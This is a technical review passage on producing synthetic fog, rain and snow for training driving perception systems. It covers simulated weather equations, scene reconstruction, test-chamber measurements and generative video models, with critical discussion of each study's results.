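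A program that adds only rain streaks and haze to a recording leaves the road as dry as it was when filmed, and omits headlamp reflections, drops on the lens and spray behind lorries. Learned methods can make a street look wet, but nobody knows how much rain the resulting image represents.

*LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) describes a method that places snowflakes at random in the plane each laser sweeps and adjusts each beam's measurement for the flakes it hits. The method also models wet ground. Detectors trained on the simulated scans improved consistently on real snowy scans without getting worse in clear weather. However, the method doesn't simulate settled snow, which changes the shapes the lidar measures by burying kerbs, forming rounded heaps along road edges and covering the roofs of parked cars. It therefore fills the snowfall cells in the earlier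 example better than those with a snow-covered surface.

In *Semantic-Aware, Physics-Informed, Geometry-Grounded Weather Video Synthesis*, Qian, Savov and colleagues (2026) simulate raindrops and snowflakes under gravity, wind and turbulence, and align them with the ground and the moving camera of a real video. A generative video model then adds the weather to the video, including wet or snowy surfaces. Adding these videos to the training data raised the mIoU of two networks by 5.4 to 14.5 points on real rain and snow from two datasets. These gains are large, but they were measured against networks trained without added weather, so they do not show whether the improvement came from the simulated particles or the altered scenery.

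### Clear2Fog

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) works on a larger scale, with 270,000 images from the Waymo Open dataset. Its pipeline, Clear2Fog, adds fog to camera images with Koschmieder's law and to lidar scans with the method of Hahner and colleagues, but the experiments use only the camera images.

Clear2Fog uses a neural network to estimate distances from a single picture. Filling in the sparse lidar distances instead was more accurate nearby, but it placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, so the sky stayed clear while the street disappeared in fog. The network's estimates were off by 15 per cent on average in a test on real roads. For an object at 25 metres in dense fog, an error of that size makes the transmitted light about a quarter too strong or a fifth too weak.

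Clear2Fog estimates the atmospheric light from pixels more than a kilometre away. It keeps the light's brightness within a range measured on over 2,000 real foggy images and removes its colour, because a blue sky would otherwise produce blue fog. Twenty-two people made 440 comparisons of Clear2Fog with Multifog KITTI, an earlier foggy version of the KITTI recordings, and chose Clear2Fog as more realistic in 93 per cent of them.

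Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on fog with either a single visibility of 150 metres or a mixture of five levels from 50 to 300 metres. They used between 10 and 100 per cent of the images and trained each version three times. Their main finding is that detectors trained on 75 per cent of the mixed-fog images matched those trained on all of the single-density images, meaning that a statistical test found no significant difference in three of four comparisons. With three runs each, the test would miss all but fairly large differences.

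In the fourth comparison, the mixture was significantly worse, with an mAP of 0.3106 against 0.3191 on test images at 150 metres. Single-density training with 75 per cent of the images scored 0.3133, so mixing did not reduce the number of images needed. The mixture was better on test images with mixed fog, where it scored 0.3027 at 75 per cent and the single density scored 0.2980. Any saving is also in synthetic images, which are easy to produce, and does not address the shortage of real ones.

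All of these tests used computed fog. On 1,140 real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog, the order reversed.

| Training images | mAP in computed mixed fog | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.2489 | 0.0653 |
| fog at 150 metres | 0.3046 | 0.0630 |
| mixed fog | 0.3119 | 0.0590 |

The detector that scored best on synthetic fog scored worst on real fog. The very low scores in real fog probably come mostly from differences in cameras, places and annotation habits, since the score of the detector trained on clear images dropped just as much. The differences between the three detectors are small, but the synthetic fog clearly gave no advantage.

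The researchers then trained the detectors further on part of the real foggy images and tested them on the rest, about 170 images. A detector trained only on the real images scored 0.2553.

| First trained on | Default learning rate | Ten times the default |
|---|---|---|
| Clear2Fog, 150 metres | 0.2450 | 0.2567 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed | 0.2487 | 0.2610 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.2357 | 0.2670 |

With the default learning rate, adding synthetic fog made the result worse. With the higher rate, it helped, but the largest gain over training on real images alone was only 0.0117. That gain came from Multifog KITTI, the fog that people had found less realistic, while the best gain from Clear2Fog's images was 0.0057. Mohamed and Huang compare these results with a single real-only score, so some of the gain may come from the search for a better learning rate. In a separate test that started from KITTI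 images, gains reached 0.0234, but scores varied by about 0.01 between runs. For a team with a thousand real foggy images, synthetic fog therefore helps modestly and needs careful tuning, and how realistic it looks to people is a poor guide to which fog to use.

### The same equations on simulator scenes

FogDrive, a dataset that Panwar and colleagues recorded in CARLA, applies the same camera and lidar equations to a simulated world. The simulator supplies the exact distance at every pixel, which avoids the errors in Clear2Fog's distance estimates. FogDrive has three fog levels, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Half of its 666 scenes take place at night, when a constant atmospheric light describes fog poorly.

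Panwar and colleagues first tested whether training on a mixture of fog densities helps two 3D detectors, one using lidar alone and the other lidar and cameras. They trained each detector on light fog, dense fog, a small mixture or a large mixture, and tested it at three fog densities. A mixture gave the highest mAP in five of the six combinations of detector and test density. The exception was the detector with cameras in dense fog, which scored 0.776 after training on dense fog alone, 0.750 after the small mixture and 0.724 after the large one. They describe the small mixture as equal in size to the single-density sets, but it contained about 24 per cent of the scenes, compared with 20 per cent for each of those sets. They also chose the best stage of training separately for each test set, which favours lucky results. An advantage from mixing is plausible, and Clear2Fog also suggests one,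 but differences of 1 or 2 points in this experiment are weak evidence.

The second experiment tested dehazing programs, which remove fog from an image before detection. Researchers often judge them by how closely the output matches the clear original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the difference pixel by pixel, in decibels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns. Higher scores are better for both. The table shows results for three programs in light fog, each followed by a detector trained on clear images.

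| Image given to the detector | PSNR | SSIM | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| foggy, unprocessed | 14.0 | 0.746 | 0.561 |
| dark channel prior (2009) | 13.0 | 0.648 | 0.627 |
| DehazeFormer-S | 14.8 | 0.761 | 0.585 |
| DehazeFormer-S, retrained on FogDrive | 26.4 | 0.890 | 0.609 |

The 2009 method, which involves no training, had the worst image quality by both measures, below even the foggy image, but gave the best detection. It exaggerates contrast, which makes the picture look wrong but the outlines of cars easy to find. The Clear2Fog study similarly found that people's preferences did not match the detector's performance. A team that chooses its synthetic fog by image quality may therefore choose badly.

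Training the detector directly on fog worked better than any dehazing, with an mAP of 0.693 in light fog, 0.716 at 100 metres and 0.647 in dense fog. A detector trained and tested on clear images scored 0.692. Where detection surprisingly improved on clear images, Panwar and colleagues attribute this to fog hiding distracting background while the annotated cars, all within 100 metres, remain visible. The noise problem may also contribute. In dense fog, a car 70 metres away keeps 1.5 per cent of its contrast, at most four of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. A network can detect such a small difference in a computed image, but camera noise could hide it in a photograph.

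In a third experiment, adding radar to cameras and lidar raised mAP by about 0.01 at every density. The gain was smallest in dense fog, although fog barely affects radar. The simulated radar covered only the front and did not record echo strength, so the result is weak evidence about real radar. All the FogDrive tests used synthetic fog on synthetic streets, and the paper advises checking any result on real measurements before relying on it.

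### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Adding fog leaves the camera where it was and the cars where they were. To change those, engineers can turn a recording into a 3D model of the scene and render new images from it. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues introduced one way of doing this, the neural radiance field, in *NeRF* (2020). A neural network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour c and a density σ, which is high inside solid objects and zero in clear air. To compute a pixel, a program follows its line of sight in short steps of length δ and adds up

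C = Σ Tᵢ (1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)) cᵢ

where Tᵢ is the share of light that gets from step i to the camera through everything in front of it. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the recorded ones.

This is a more general form of the fog equation. If the air between the camera and a solid surface of colour J has constant density β and colour A, the sum becomes J t + A(1 − t). A team can therefore add uniform fog to a reconstructed scene by giving the empty space a constant density.

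Gaussian splatting, which Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the network with many soft-edged ellipsoids, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. The program projects them onto the image and blends them from front to back, which is fast enough for real-time use.

UniSim (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separates the static background from the road users and represents each road user in its own box. An engineer can then delete a car, shift it into another lane or add one from a different recording, and the system renders camera images and lidar scans of the new scene. NeuRAD, from Tonderski, Lindström and colleagues, also models laser pulses that never return and the movement of the car during a single exposure or lidar turn. Modelling that movement is a clear advance over CARLA's lidar, which freezes the scene during each measurement. SplatAD, from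 Hess, Lindström and colleagues, does the same kind of simulation with Gaussian splatting.

### Moved cameras, inserted animals and new light

A reconstruction is reliable along the recorded path, where it was trained to match real images, but errors in its geometry begin to show away from that path. Suppose the model places a parked car at 21 metres when it is really at 20, and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. If the virtual camera moves 20 centimetres to the side, the car appears half a pixel from its correct position, which nobody would notice. If it moves 3 metres, roughly one lane, the error is 7 pixels. Geometry errors also make lane markings bend and can make thin poles appear twice.

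The recording also contains no data on surfaces the car's sensors never captured. If the car drove past a parked van once, the far side of the van is missing, and a simulated camera in the next lane may point straight at it. UniSim fills such areas with a network trained to complete them and uses learned priors on vehicle shape. This works for vehicles because the data contains many of them, but the filled-in areas are guesses, and a detector's score on them depends partly on how good the guesses are.

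To insert a rare object such as a deer into a recorded road scene, an engineer needs a 3D model of it, either made by an artist or reconstructed from another recording. The program must hide whatever is behind the deer in the image, remove the lidar points that the deer would block, and add points on its body in the sensor's scan pattern. The deer also needs a shadow and the same light as the road. If it is slightly sharper or brighter than its surroundings, a detector can learn to find the edges of inserted objects instead of deer. Its score on synthetic deer would then rise without any improvement on real ones.

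Relighting a scene is even harder, because a reconstruction normally stores colours as the camera recorded them, with sunlight and shadows included. A grey road in bright light can look identical to a paler road in dim light, so an engineer can't tell from the recording alone how much of a pixel's brightness comes from the surface and how much from the sun. To turn day into night, the engineer has to use assumptions to separate the two, then add lamplight that was not in the recording. Adding a deer in night fog to a daytime recording requires relighting the scene as well as inserting the animal and simulating the fog.

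Qian and colleagues criticise existing methods that add weather to reconstructed scenes, because hand-made effects lack variety and any error in the reconstruction spoils the result. Most such methods also need separate training for each scene. Fog in a recording hides the surfaces that the model has to learn, so the engineer has to start from a drive in clear weather and compute the fog, with the same assumptions about density and light as before.

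## Fog chambers and rain halls

Computed fog depends on assumptions about droplets, lighting and sensor noise. A fog chamber or rain hall removes most of these assumptions because the water, light and sensor are real. It also has two advantages over recording on a road. Instruments measure the visibility or rain rate while the sensors record, and the team can record the same scene in clear air first, so any change in the data comes from the weather.

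### Three facilities and some newer ones

Much of the published work comes from three indoor facilities. Cerema, a French public research body, runs one in Clermont-Ferrand. The Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) has a much longer hall, and the CARISSMA research centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, has the third.

| | Cerema (older chamber) | JARI | CARISSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 30 by 5.5 m | 200 by 15 m | 1,260 m² for fog, 50 by 4 m for rain |
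| Visibility in fog | 10 m upwards | 10 to 80 m | 6 m upwards |
| Rain | 17 to 175 mm/h | 30, 50 or 80 mm/h, over 100 m | 16 to 98 mm/h |

Cerema's chamber makes two kinds of fog, as Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) describe in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*. One imitates radiation fog, which forms on clear nights, with droplets averaging 2 micrometres, and the other imitates advection fog, with droplets averaging 6 micrometres. The air in the chamber is not quite saturated, so the droplets slowly evaporate, according to Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*. Operators can spray more water to hold visibility steady, or let the fog thin out. In one run, visibility rose from 10 to more than 300 metres in about ten minutes, and the lidar recorded every density in between.

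JARI's hall has three marked lanes, so a car can drive through the simulated weather. For *LIBRE*, Carballo, Lambert and colleagues (2020) drove through it at 15 to 25 kilometres an hour with ten different lidars. The hall also has a xenon lamp that imitates a low sun.

Newer facilities are larger. Cerema planned to open a replacement chamber with "large dimensions" and more even lighting in October 2024, and its *Acquisition d'un dispositif de production d'hydrométéores artificiels et équipements associés* (2025) is a tender for new equipment to make artificial rain and fog. The experiments below used the older chamber. An outdoor rain plant in Austria, 100 metres long and 10 metres high, has operated since October 2022, according to the instrument maker Campbell Scientific.

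A laboratory of more than 5,000 square metres opened in Chongqing, China, in February 2026. It can simulate visibility from 10 metres to 1 kilometre and rainfall from 10 to 150 millimetres an hour, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). CarNewsChina's *First ADAS lab simulating extreme traffic environments completed in China* (2026) reports tests at up to 130 kilometres an hour. A laboratory that size leaves little room for a car to reach that speed and stop, so the cars presumably run on rollers.

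### How instruments measure fog and rain

A transmissometer shines a light across a known length L of fog and measures the share T that arrives. With the definition of meteorological visibility used earlier, the result is

V = 3L / (−ln T)

If 22 per cent of the light remains after 10 metres, visibility is 20 metres. An error of one percentage point in this measurement shifts the calculated visibility by about half a metre. When visibility is 1,000 metres, the same error shifts it by more than 250 metres. Over a path this short, the instrument is therefore much more reliable in dense fog than in light fog. Cerema also has an instrument that sorts fog droplets by size, from 0.4 to 40 micrometres.

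Rain rate is the depth of water that falls in an hour, and the simplest way to measure it is to collect the water. A disdrometer instead measures individual drops. According to ACTRIS, a European network for atmospheric research, the sensor records the intensity and duration of the shadow each drop casts as it falls through a beam of light. The intensity gives the drop's size, and the duration then gives its speed.

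The rain rate does not determine the drop sizes. A drop of diameter D holds water in proportion to D³ but blocks light in proportion to D², so the same amount of water blocks more light as small drops than as large ones. If all drops have the same diameter D and fall at speed v, a rain rate R weakens light by

β = 3R / (Dv)

per metre. JARI's sprinklers make drops of 0.64 or 1.4 millimetres, which would fall at about 2.6 and 5.2 metres a second in nature. At 80 millimetres an hour, the small drops would cut visibility to about 75 metres and the large ones to about 330. Someone who knows only the rain rate cannot tell which it was.

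Disdrometers are also hard to calibrate. According to EURAMET, the association of Europe's national measurement institutes, calibrating gauges that collect no water requires artificial drops of known size, frequency and speed. A European standard for testing such gauges in the laboratory, EN 18097, appeared in January 2026, according to the standards body SIST (2026). *Rain Validation* describes how, before then, one team judged its disdrometer unsuitable for measuring the intensity of artificial rain and instead collected water over a known area for 30 minutes.

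### Lidar range in fog of known density

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, compared four car lidars in Cerema's chamber. A person moved boards of 5, 50 and 90 per cent reflectivity away from the sensors, and the researchers noted the last distance at which each board still produced a point. At visibilities below 40 metres, the lidars lost even the 90 per cent board at less than 25 metres. In clear air, two of these models can detect a surface of 80 per cent reflectivity at 120 metres. Three of the four lidars performed within half a metre of each other, and an older model did worse. The researchers attribute the similarity partly to the eye-safety rules that limit the power of all such lasers.

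When a lidar pulse produced several echoes, keeping the last one instead of the strongest preserved more of the scene. Combined with an adjusted noise threshold, this added only a few metres of range. The lidars' automatic control set laser power to only level 5 of 7 on average. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that strong echoes from nearby fog made it reduce the power when distant objects needed more.

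Li and colleagues left the target in place and let the fog thin out. They recorded the visibility at which a newer lidar first measured the correct distance, which they call the disappear visibility. This was 77 metres for one point on the 5 per cent board at 15 metres. Two traffic signs at the same distance were fully detectable at a visibility of 15 metres. They then fitted a statistical model to their measurements, and the table gives the visibility it predicts the lidar needs.

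| Distance to target | Darkest surfaces | Most reflective signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 80 m | 10 m |
| 15 m | 99 m | 11 m |
| 20 m | 103 m | 12 m |
| 25 m | 135 m | 14 m |

Beyond 20 metres, the predictions for the darkest surfaces were off by an average of at least 22 metres, so the last two values in that column are rough. The difference between the columns is still far too large to be an error.

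Reflectivity matters for detecting people in dark clothes. The lower half of the test dummy reflected about as little as the 5 per cent board, so the lidar lost sight of the dummy's legs before its upper body. On a car, the number plate was the first part to appear and the tyres and windows were among the last. The fog program of Hahner and colleagues cannot reproduce this because it gives every surface the same reflectivity, so a detector trained on its output gets no examples of cars with only the number plate visible.

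### Cameras, and a pedestrian in front of radar and lidar

A gated camera emits pulses of infrared laser light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. In Cerema's chamber, Bijelic and colleagues opened the shutter 90 billionths of a second after each pulse. Light takes that long to travel 13.5 metres and back, so most of the light scattered by nearer fog arrived before the shutter opened. They compared this camera with a standard one on a car with its high beams on.

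At a visibility of 30 to 40 metres, the standard image showed only retroreflective objects such as a construction sign, while the gated image showed the mannequins at the end of the chamber. The researchers then added a car facing the camera with its high beams on. Even at 50 to 60 metres of visibility, the standard image showed only large blobs of light near the car, but the gated image was hardly affected.

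This is strong evidence that gating removes scattered light. It is weaker evidence about detection, because the researchers compared the images by eye, contrast and entropy, a measure of how widely brightness values spread. Noise also raises entropy, and FogDrive's dehazing results show that image quality can be a poor guide to detection.

*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) reports tests at CARISSMA with a stationary adult dummy placed at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres. The team recorded the dummy with radar and lidar for five seconds at a time in clear air, in rain of 16 and 98 millimetres an hour, and in fog with visibilities of 20 and 6 metres. They counted the dummy as detected if it produced an average of at least ten lidar points or one radar point. They also recorded each condition without the dummy and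 subtracted the lidar points that came from the water.

Fog affected the lidar far more than the radar. In the heaviest rain, the radar recorded more points than expected at ranges up to 15 metres, which the researchers attribute to the rain. Counting points without checking their source would therefore make the radar look better in heavy rain.

*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman et al., 2023) used the same hall to test sensors on a white car approaching from 20 metres. The lidar recorded about 14,000 points on the dry ground, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog with 8 metres' visibility. The radar registered raindrops out to 5 metres in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. A camera-based detector trained on real traffic had lower confidence in the fog except at short range. At night it often missed the car altogether, but no lamp lit the car from the front, as an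 oncoming vehicle's headlamps would on a road.

### How far artificial weather is from natural weather

The most obvious limit is length, because denser fog cannot fully make up for a shorter distance. The share of light that gets through depends only on distance divided by visibility, so a pedestrian at 20 metres in 20-metre visibility has the same contrast as one at 60 metres in 60-metre visibility. But the nearer pedestrian is three times as tall in the image and returns nine times as many lidar points, which makes the test easier. The denser fog also sends back about three times as much light from close to the sensor, which makes it harder, and these effects do not cancel out. JARI's hall is long enough to avoid the problem.

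The objects are artificial too. A mannequin lacks the leg movement that helps a radar identify a person. The reflective boards get wet in the fog and become shinier. Bijelic and colleagues did not heat the boards, because heating would have disturbed the fog, and they regard their lidar ranges as an upper bound.

Fog in a chamber can be more uniform than natural fog, although in the CARISSMA hall a nominal visibility of 20 metres varied between 17 and 23. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a lidar dataset, deliberately uses patchy fog, produced by a stage fog machine between the sensor and parked vehicles. It compares the strength of each echo with the same echo in clear air, and classes a sequence as hard if less than 40 per cent remains on average. This measures the fog's effect on the object's echo directly, but it gives no visibility to compare with a weather report.

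The light in the halls differs from daylight. JARI's *Specific Environment Area* lists ceiling lamps of 200 to 1,600 lux, while a foggy day outdoors usually has several thousand or more. The xenon lamp is too bright, with up to 200,000 lux at the lidar, about twice as bright as an overhead sun. At that level, the ten lidars returned almost nothing from the targets, the road or the wall. In the CARISSMA hall, Sezgin and colleagues measured higher image contrast in daytime fog than in dry air, the opposite of what fog does on a road. They attribute this to the site.

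Artificial rain has more serious faults. Most of the lidars at JARI detected the sprinkler water as vertical columns, which Carballo and colleagues call "rain pillars". Real rain does not produce these columns, which look like solid obstacles to a detector. A detector trained on such scans could learn to ignore thin vertical objects, including real poles.

The set rain rate is often wrong as well. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the European research project ROADVIEW.

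| Facility | Set rate (mm/h) | Measured rate (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoor field | 10 | 8.7 |
| | 25 | 17.4 |
| | 50 | 31.2 |
| Cerema | 17 | 19 |
| | 50 | 39 |
| | 101 | 83 |
| | 175 | 139 |

At the highest outdoor setting, the rain fell short of the intended amount by more than a third. The drops can also be the wrong size. HM&Co, a French hydrology group, measured the rain in another climatic chamber in 2017 and found that it was steady but that the drops tended to be smaller than in nature. A short fall can also make drops too slow. A drop that starts from rest 2 metres above the ground cannot exceed 6.3 metres a second, while a natural drop 3 millimetres across falls at about 8. Slower drops stay in the air longer, so the same rain rate puts more water in front of the sensor.

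Faults in a chamber's artificial rain can reverse a result. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in Cerema's chamber in which a lidar returned fewer points from a target as the rain grew heavier, but more again at 120 millimetres an hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and their distribution. A team that tested only the lightest and heaviest rain would underestimate how much heavy rain reduces the lidar's returns.

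Xia and colleagues propose rating each path through a rain field separately. They measured drops at 45 points across an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared their distribution by size and speed with about 10,000 samples of real rain. A perfect match would score 1. The two paths they preferred scored 0.43 and 0.46, with rain equivalent to 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres an hour. The score depends on a constant the researchers chose, so it is better suited to ranking paths than to judging how realistic any one of them is.

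### Calibrating a simulator in a chamber

A chamber recording shows the same arrangement of objects throughout, so it adds little variety to a training set. It is more useful for setting the parameters of a weather model, which can then produce any number of scenes. For CARLA's lidar, for example, the fog equation gives an attenuation rate of about 0.12 per metre at a visibility of 50 metres, 30 times the default. A team can place a board in a chamber, compare the measured echoes with the simulated ones, and correct the rate before rendering any scenes.

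Weihmayr and colleagues calibrated a model of the maximum distance at which a radar or lidar detects a pedestrian. They multiplied the signal losses given by standard formulas for rain and fog by coefficients, which they adjusted until the predicted distances matched recordings of a pedestrian dummy. They left out the recording at 15 metres because the rain fell unevenly there. The radar needed only a constant correction that did not depend on the weather. For lidar in fog, the fitted coefficient was 0.199, so the standard formula had overestimated the loss about fivefold.

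That factor probably has little to do with fog. The published equation gives the share of the signal that remains after a loss of γ decibels per kilometre over R metres as 10^(−γR/1000). The correct expression is 10^(−γR/5000), given the definition of the decibel and the pulse's return trip. The published equation therefore makes the loss in decibels five times too large, and the fit appears to have corrected for this. The chamber data exposed the discrepancy, but a fitted coefficient can compensate for errors anywhere in a model, so the fit alone could not identify the cause.

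The fitted model reportedly predicted the measurements better than the original formulas, but it was fitted to measurements from the same series, so an improvement was almost guaranteed. A stricter check would fit the coefficients at some distances and fog densities and predict the others. Even then, the hall could not test the radar's real limit, because the radar still detected the dummy in some conditions at its farthest position, 44 metres.

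Chamber length also limits other models. Bijelic and colleagues fitted a scattering formula to the brightness of their boards and suggest using it for distances beyond the chamber's 30 metres. Mohamed and Huang mention a lidar fog model designed to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre chamber. A simulator that applies either model to a pedestrian at 80 metres is extrapolating.

The recordings can still supply a few real frames for a cell that has none. A team that has rendered a deer in night fog could put a life-sized model deer in a darkened hall, fill the hall with fog, record the scene, and render the same arrangement. If the recording and the render agree in contrast and number of lidar points at several distances, the fog, lamp and sensor models are right for those conditions. The comparison would not test the simulated road, the animal's movements or the detector's response to a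 live deer.

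## Images and video from generative models

A generative model learns from recordings what fog or night looks like and then produces new images of it. In the methods described so far, an engineer has to specify the weather as an equation, a simulator setting or water from a nozzle. A generative model can reproduce effects that nobody has written an equation for, such as a wiper smearing water across a windscreen. But engineers have less control over the result. They can ask for "dense fog" but not for a visibility of 50 metres, and the model may change things they wanted to keep, including the people in the road.

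### Unpaired translation

Hardly any recordings show the same street with the same traffic both in clear air and in fog, so a network cannot learn the change from matched pairs. CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only a collection of clear images and a separate collection of foggy ones. One network, G, turns clear images into foggy ones, and another, F, turns foggy images into clear ones. A further network learns to tell G's output from real foggy photographs, while G learns to defeat it. To stop G from drawing an unrelated foggy street, training also penalises the size of

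F(G(x)) − x

which is the difference between a clear image x and the same image after a round trip through fog.

Realism here depends on the collections as a whole. If the foggy photographs show fewer pedestrians than the clear ones, which is likely because people stay in, G can make its output more convincing by removing pedestrians. The round trip should prevent this only if the foggy image keeps no trace that F can use to restore them. Chu and colleagues found in 2017 that when CycleGAN turned aerial photographs into maps, it hid the missing detail in the maps as a pattern too faint to see, then used that pattern to rebuild the photographs. G could hide a removed pedestrian in a foggy image in the same way, and F could still restore the pedestrian.

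### Diffusion models and what steers them

Most current methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, use a variant known as flow matching. During training, a program compresses a real video into a block of numbers z₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

At t = 0 the mixture of video and noise is all video, and at t = 1 it is all noise. A network receives the mixture and a caption and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the video to the noise. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction, here in 35 small steps.

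A model given only a caption generates an arbitrary foggy street. To get a foggy version of a particular drive, developers also give the model an input taken from the clear recording. Depth maps and outlines preserve the street's shape but not its colours, so a blue car may turn grey. They also preserve too much of the shape for some weather, since settled snow buries kerbs that the clear outlines still show. A layout contains only lanes and boxes around labelled objects, so the model generates everything else. RealWeather uses the clear video itself, which preserves the most detail but again requires matched pairs.

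### Cosmos-Drive-Dreams

A driving world model is a video generator trained on driving recordings to generate what a car's sensors would record under given conditions. NVIDIA first trained a general video model on tens of millions of clips, then trained it further on about 20,000 hours of driving video from six cameras. It then froze that model to preserve what it had learned about weather, and trained an added branch to follow a layout, using 750 hours of labelled video.

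Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, use these models to turn a labelled real drive into variants.

1. A program draws the labels, such as lane lines, road edges and boxes around vehicles, as the front camera would see them. The result is a moving line drawing.
2. A language model rewrites the caption for a different time of day or weather, with instructions to leave the rest of the scene alone.
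3. The video model generates four seconds of front-camera video that follow the drawing and the caption.
4. Another model extends the first two seconds to the other five cameras.
5. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, looks for defects such as distorted or vanishing objects. The program discarded 3 per cent of the videos at this step.

Each real clip yields seven variants: golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. They reuse the labels of the original drive, so nobody has to annotate them.

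Another model generates lidar scans. It treats each scan as an image, with one row for each of the 128 lasers and brightness representing distance. Unlike CARLA's lidar, it accounts for the car's movement during each rotation of the sensor. When the caption mentions rain, the generated scans lose more points, as real scans do in rain. Adding generated scans to 1,000 real clips raised a lidar detector's mAP from 0.240 to 0.250. The gain came from buses and trucks, while the score for cars fell slightly. Ren and colleagues do not break the result down by weather.

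Their lane-detection experiment does separate the weather conditions. They trained a detector on 2,000 real clips, either alone or with an equal number of synthetic clips in each pass through the data, and tested it on 2,800 other real clips. They compared this with Albumentations, a software library that darkens images or overlays haze and streaks without using any information about the scene. The table gives F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

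| Training data | All conditions | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| real clips and simple filters | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| real clips and generated clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Generated clips raised the score by about 5 points in rain and fog. The paper reports these gains relative to the starting score, as 10.4 and 9.4 per cent. Simple filters achieved about half of the gain in rain and fog and a third of the gain at night. On a smaller set of 504 training clips from Waymo Open, filters did little for extreme weather. F1 was 0.378 with real clips alone, 0.369 to 0.389 with filters, and 0.404 to 0.417 with generated clips. The generator therefore seems to contribute something that filters do not, but the paper gives no measure of variation between training runs.

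Vehicle detection improved too. The scores below are a form of average precision that allows some error in distance, which a single camera estimates poorly.

| Real clips | Generated clips added | All conditions | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none | 0.299 | 0.280 | 0.265 | 0.285 |
| 2,000 | equal number | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.321 |
| 20,000 | none | 0.459 | 0.432 | 0.418 | 0.448 |
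| 20,000 | equal number | 0.489 | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.478 |

With 2,000 real clips, adding generated clips raised the detector's score by 0.043 in fog and 0.038 overall. With 20,000, the gains were 0.024 in fog and 0.030 overall. Since the gains in fog were similar to those overall, much of the benefit probably comes from more varied training images rather than knowledge of fog. Using ten times as many real clips raised the fog score by 0.153, over three times as much as the generated clips did. For a detector that used all six cameras, adding one generated clip for every two real ones raised the fog score from 0.320 to 0.328, but adding equal numbers lowered it to 0.317. These results cover only vehicles, so they are not evidence about pedestrians.

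Ren and colleagues also report that adding generated clips improved a detector trained on 1,000 human-labelled clips by 14.5 points, about as much as training on 9.3 times as many real clips would have. But they generated the clips from automatic labels of 52,000 other drives, and the baseline detector was not trained on any of those drives. A fairer baseline would add the 52,000 recordings themselves, with the same labels.

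### Learning from real bad weather

RealWeather takes its fog, rain and snow from 7,000 real two-second videos of bad weather. These videos have no clear versions, so Ning and colleagues make them and then improve them in stages.

1. They remove falling rain and snow from a real bad-weather video, edit its first frame to look clear, and use a model that follows depth and outlines to carry the clear look through the remaining frames. The result is a little artificial, without glare or motion blur.
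2. They train the model to turn the artificial clear videos into the real bad-weather ones. The target is real, so the model learns real weather.
3. They use this model to add bad weather to 1,000 real clear videos, and train it on these pairs in the reverse direction.
4. The reverse model then makes more realistic clear versions of real bad-weather videos, and these become the inputs for another round of training in the original direction.

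A vision-language model rated the realism of the finished videos at 4.99 out of 5, compared with 4.82 for the next best method. Ning and colleagues did not train or test a detector on the videos, and in the Clear2Fog experiments, the fog that people judged more realistic did not make better training data. Users control the weather only through text and cannot specify where snow settles or puddles form. The video generator produces 2.5 frames a second on eight data-centre processors, so an hour of video at 25 frames a second takes ten hours to generate.

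*Beyond the Camera* (Chowdhury, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compares a world model's output with real sensor data in bad weather. Given half a second of real recording, the model forecasts the next two seconds of camera, thermal camera and lidar data. The test set has 58 sequences in clear air, fog, and light and heavy rain and snow.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that repeating the last real frame gave a mean lidar error of 5.71 metres, compared with 6.81 for a model trained on lidar alone and 4.68 for one that used all three sensors. In fog, the lidar-only model's error was 4.85 metres larger than that of repetition, although 23 of its 35 training sequences were foggy. They also ran a standard detector on the camera images, which scored an F1 of 0.607 on the real future frames, 0.447 on those from the camera-only model and 0.301 on the repeated frame. In one foggy scene, a predicted vehicle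 differed from the real one and changed from one run of the model to the next.

### Waymo's World Model

In February 2026, the robotaxi operator Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar scans. Engineers can change the car's path, the road layout and other road users, or set the weather and time of day with a text description. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

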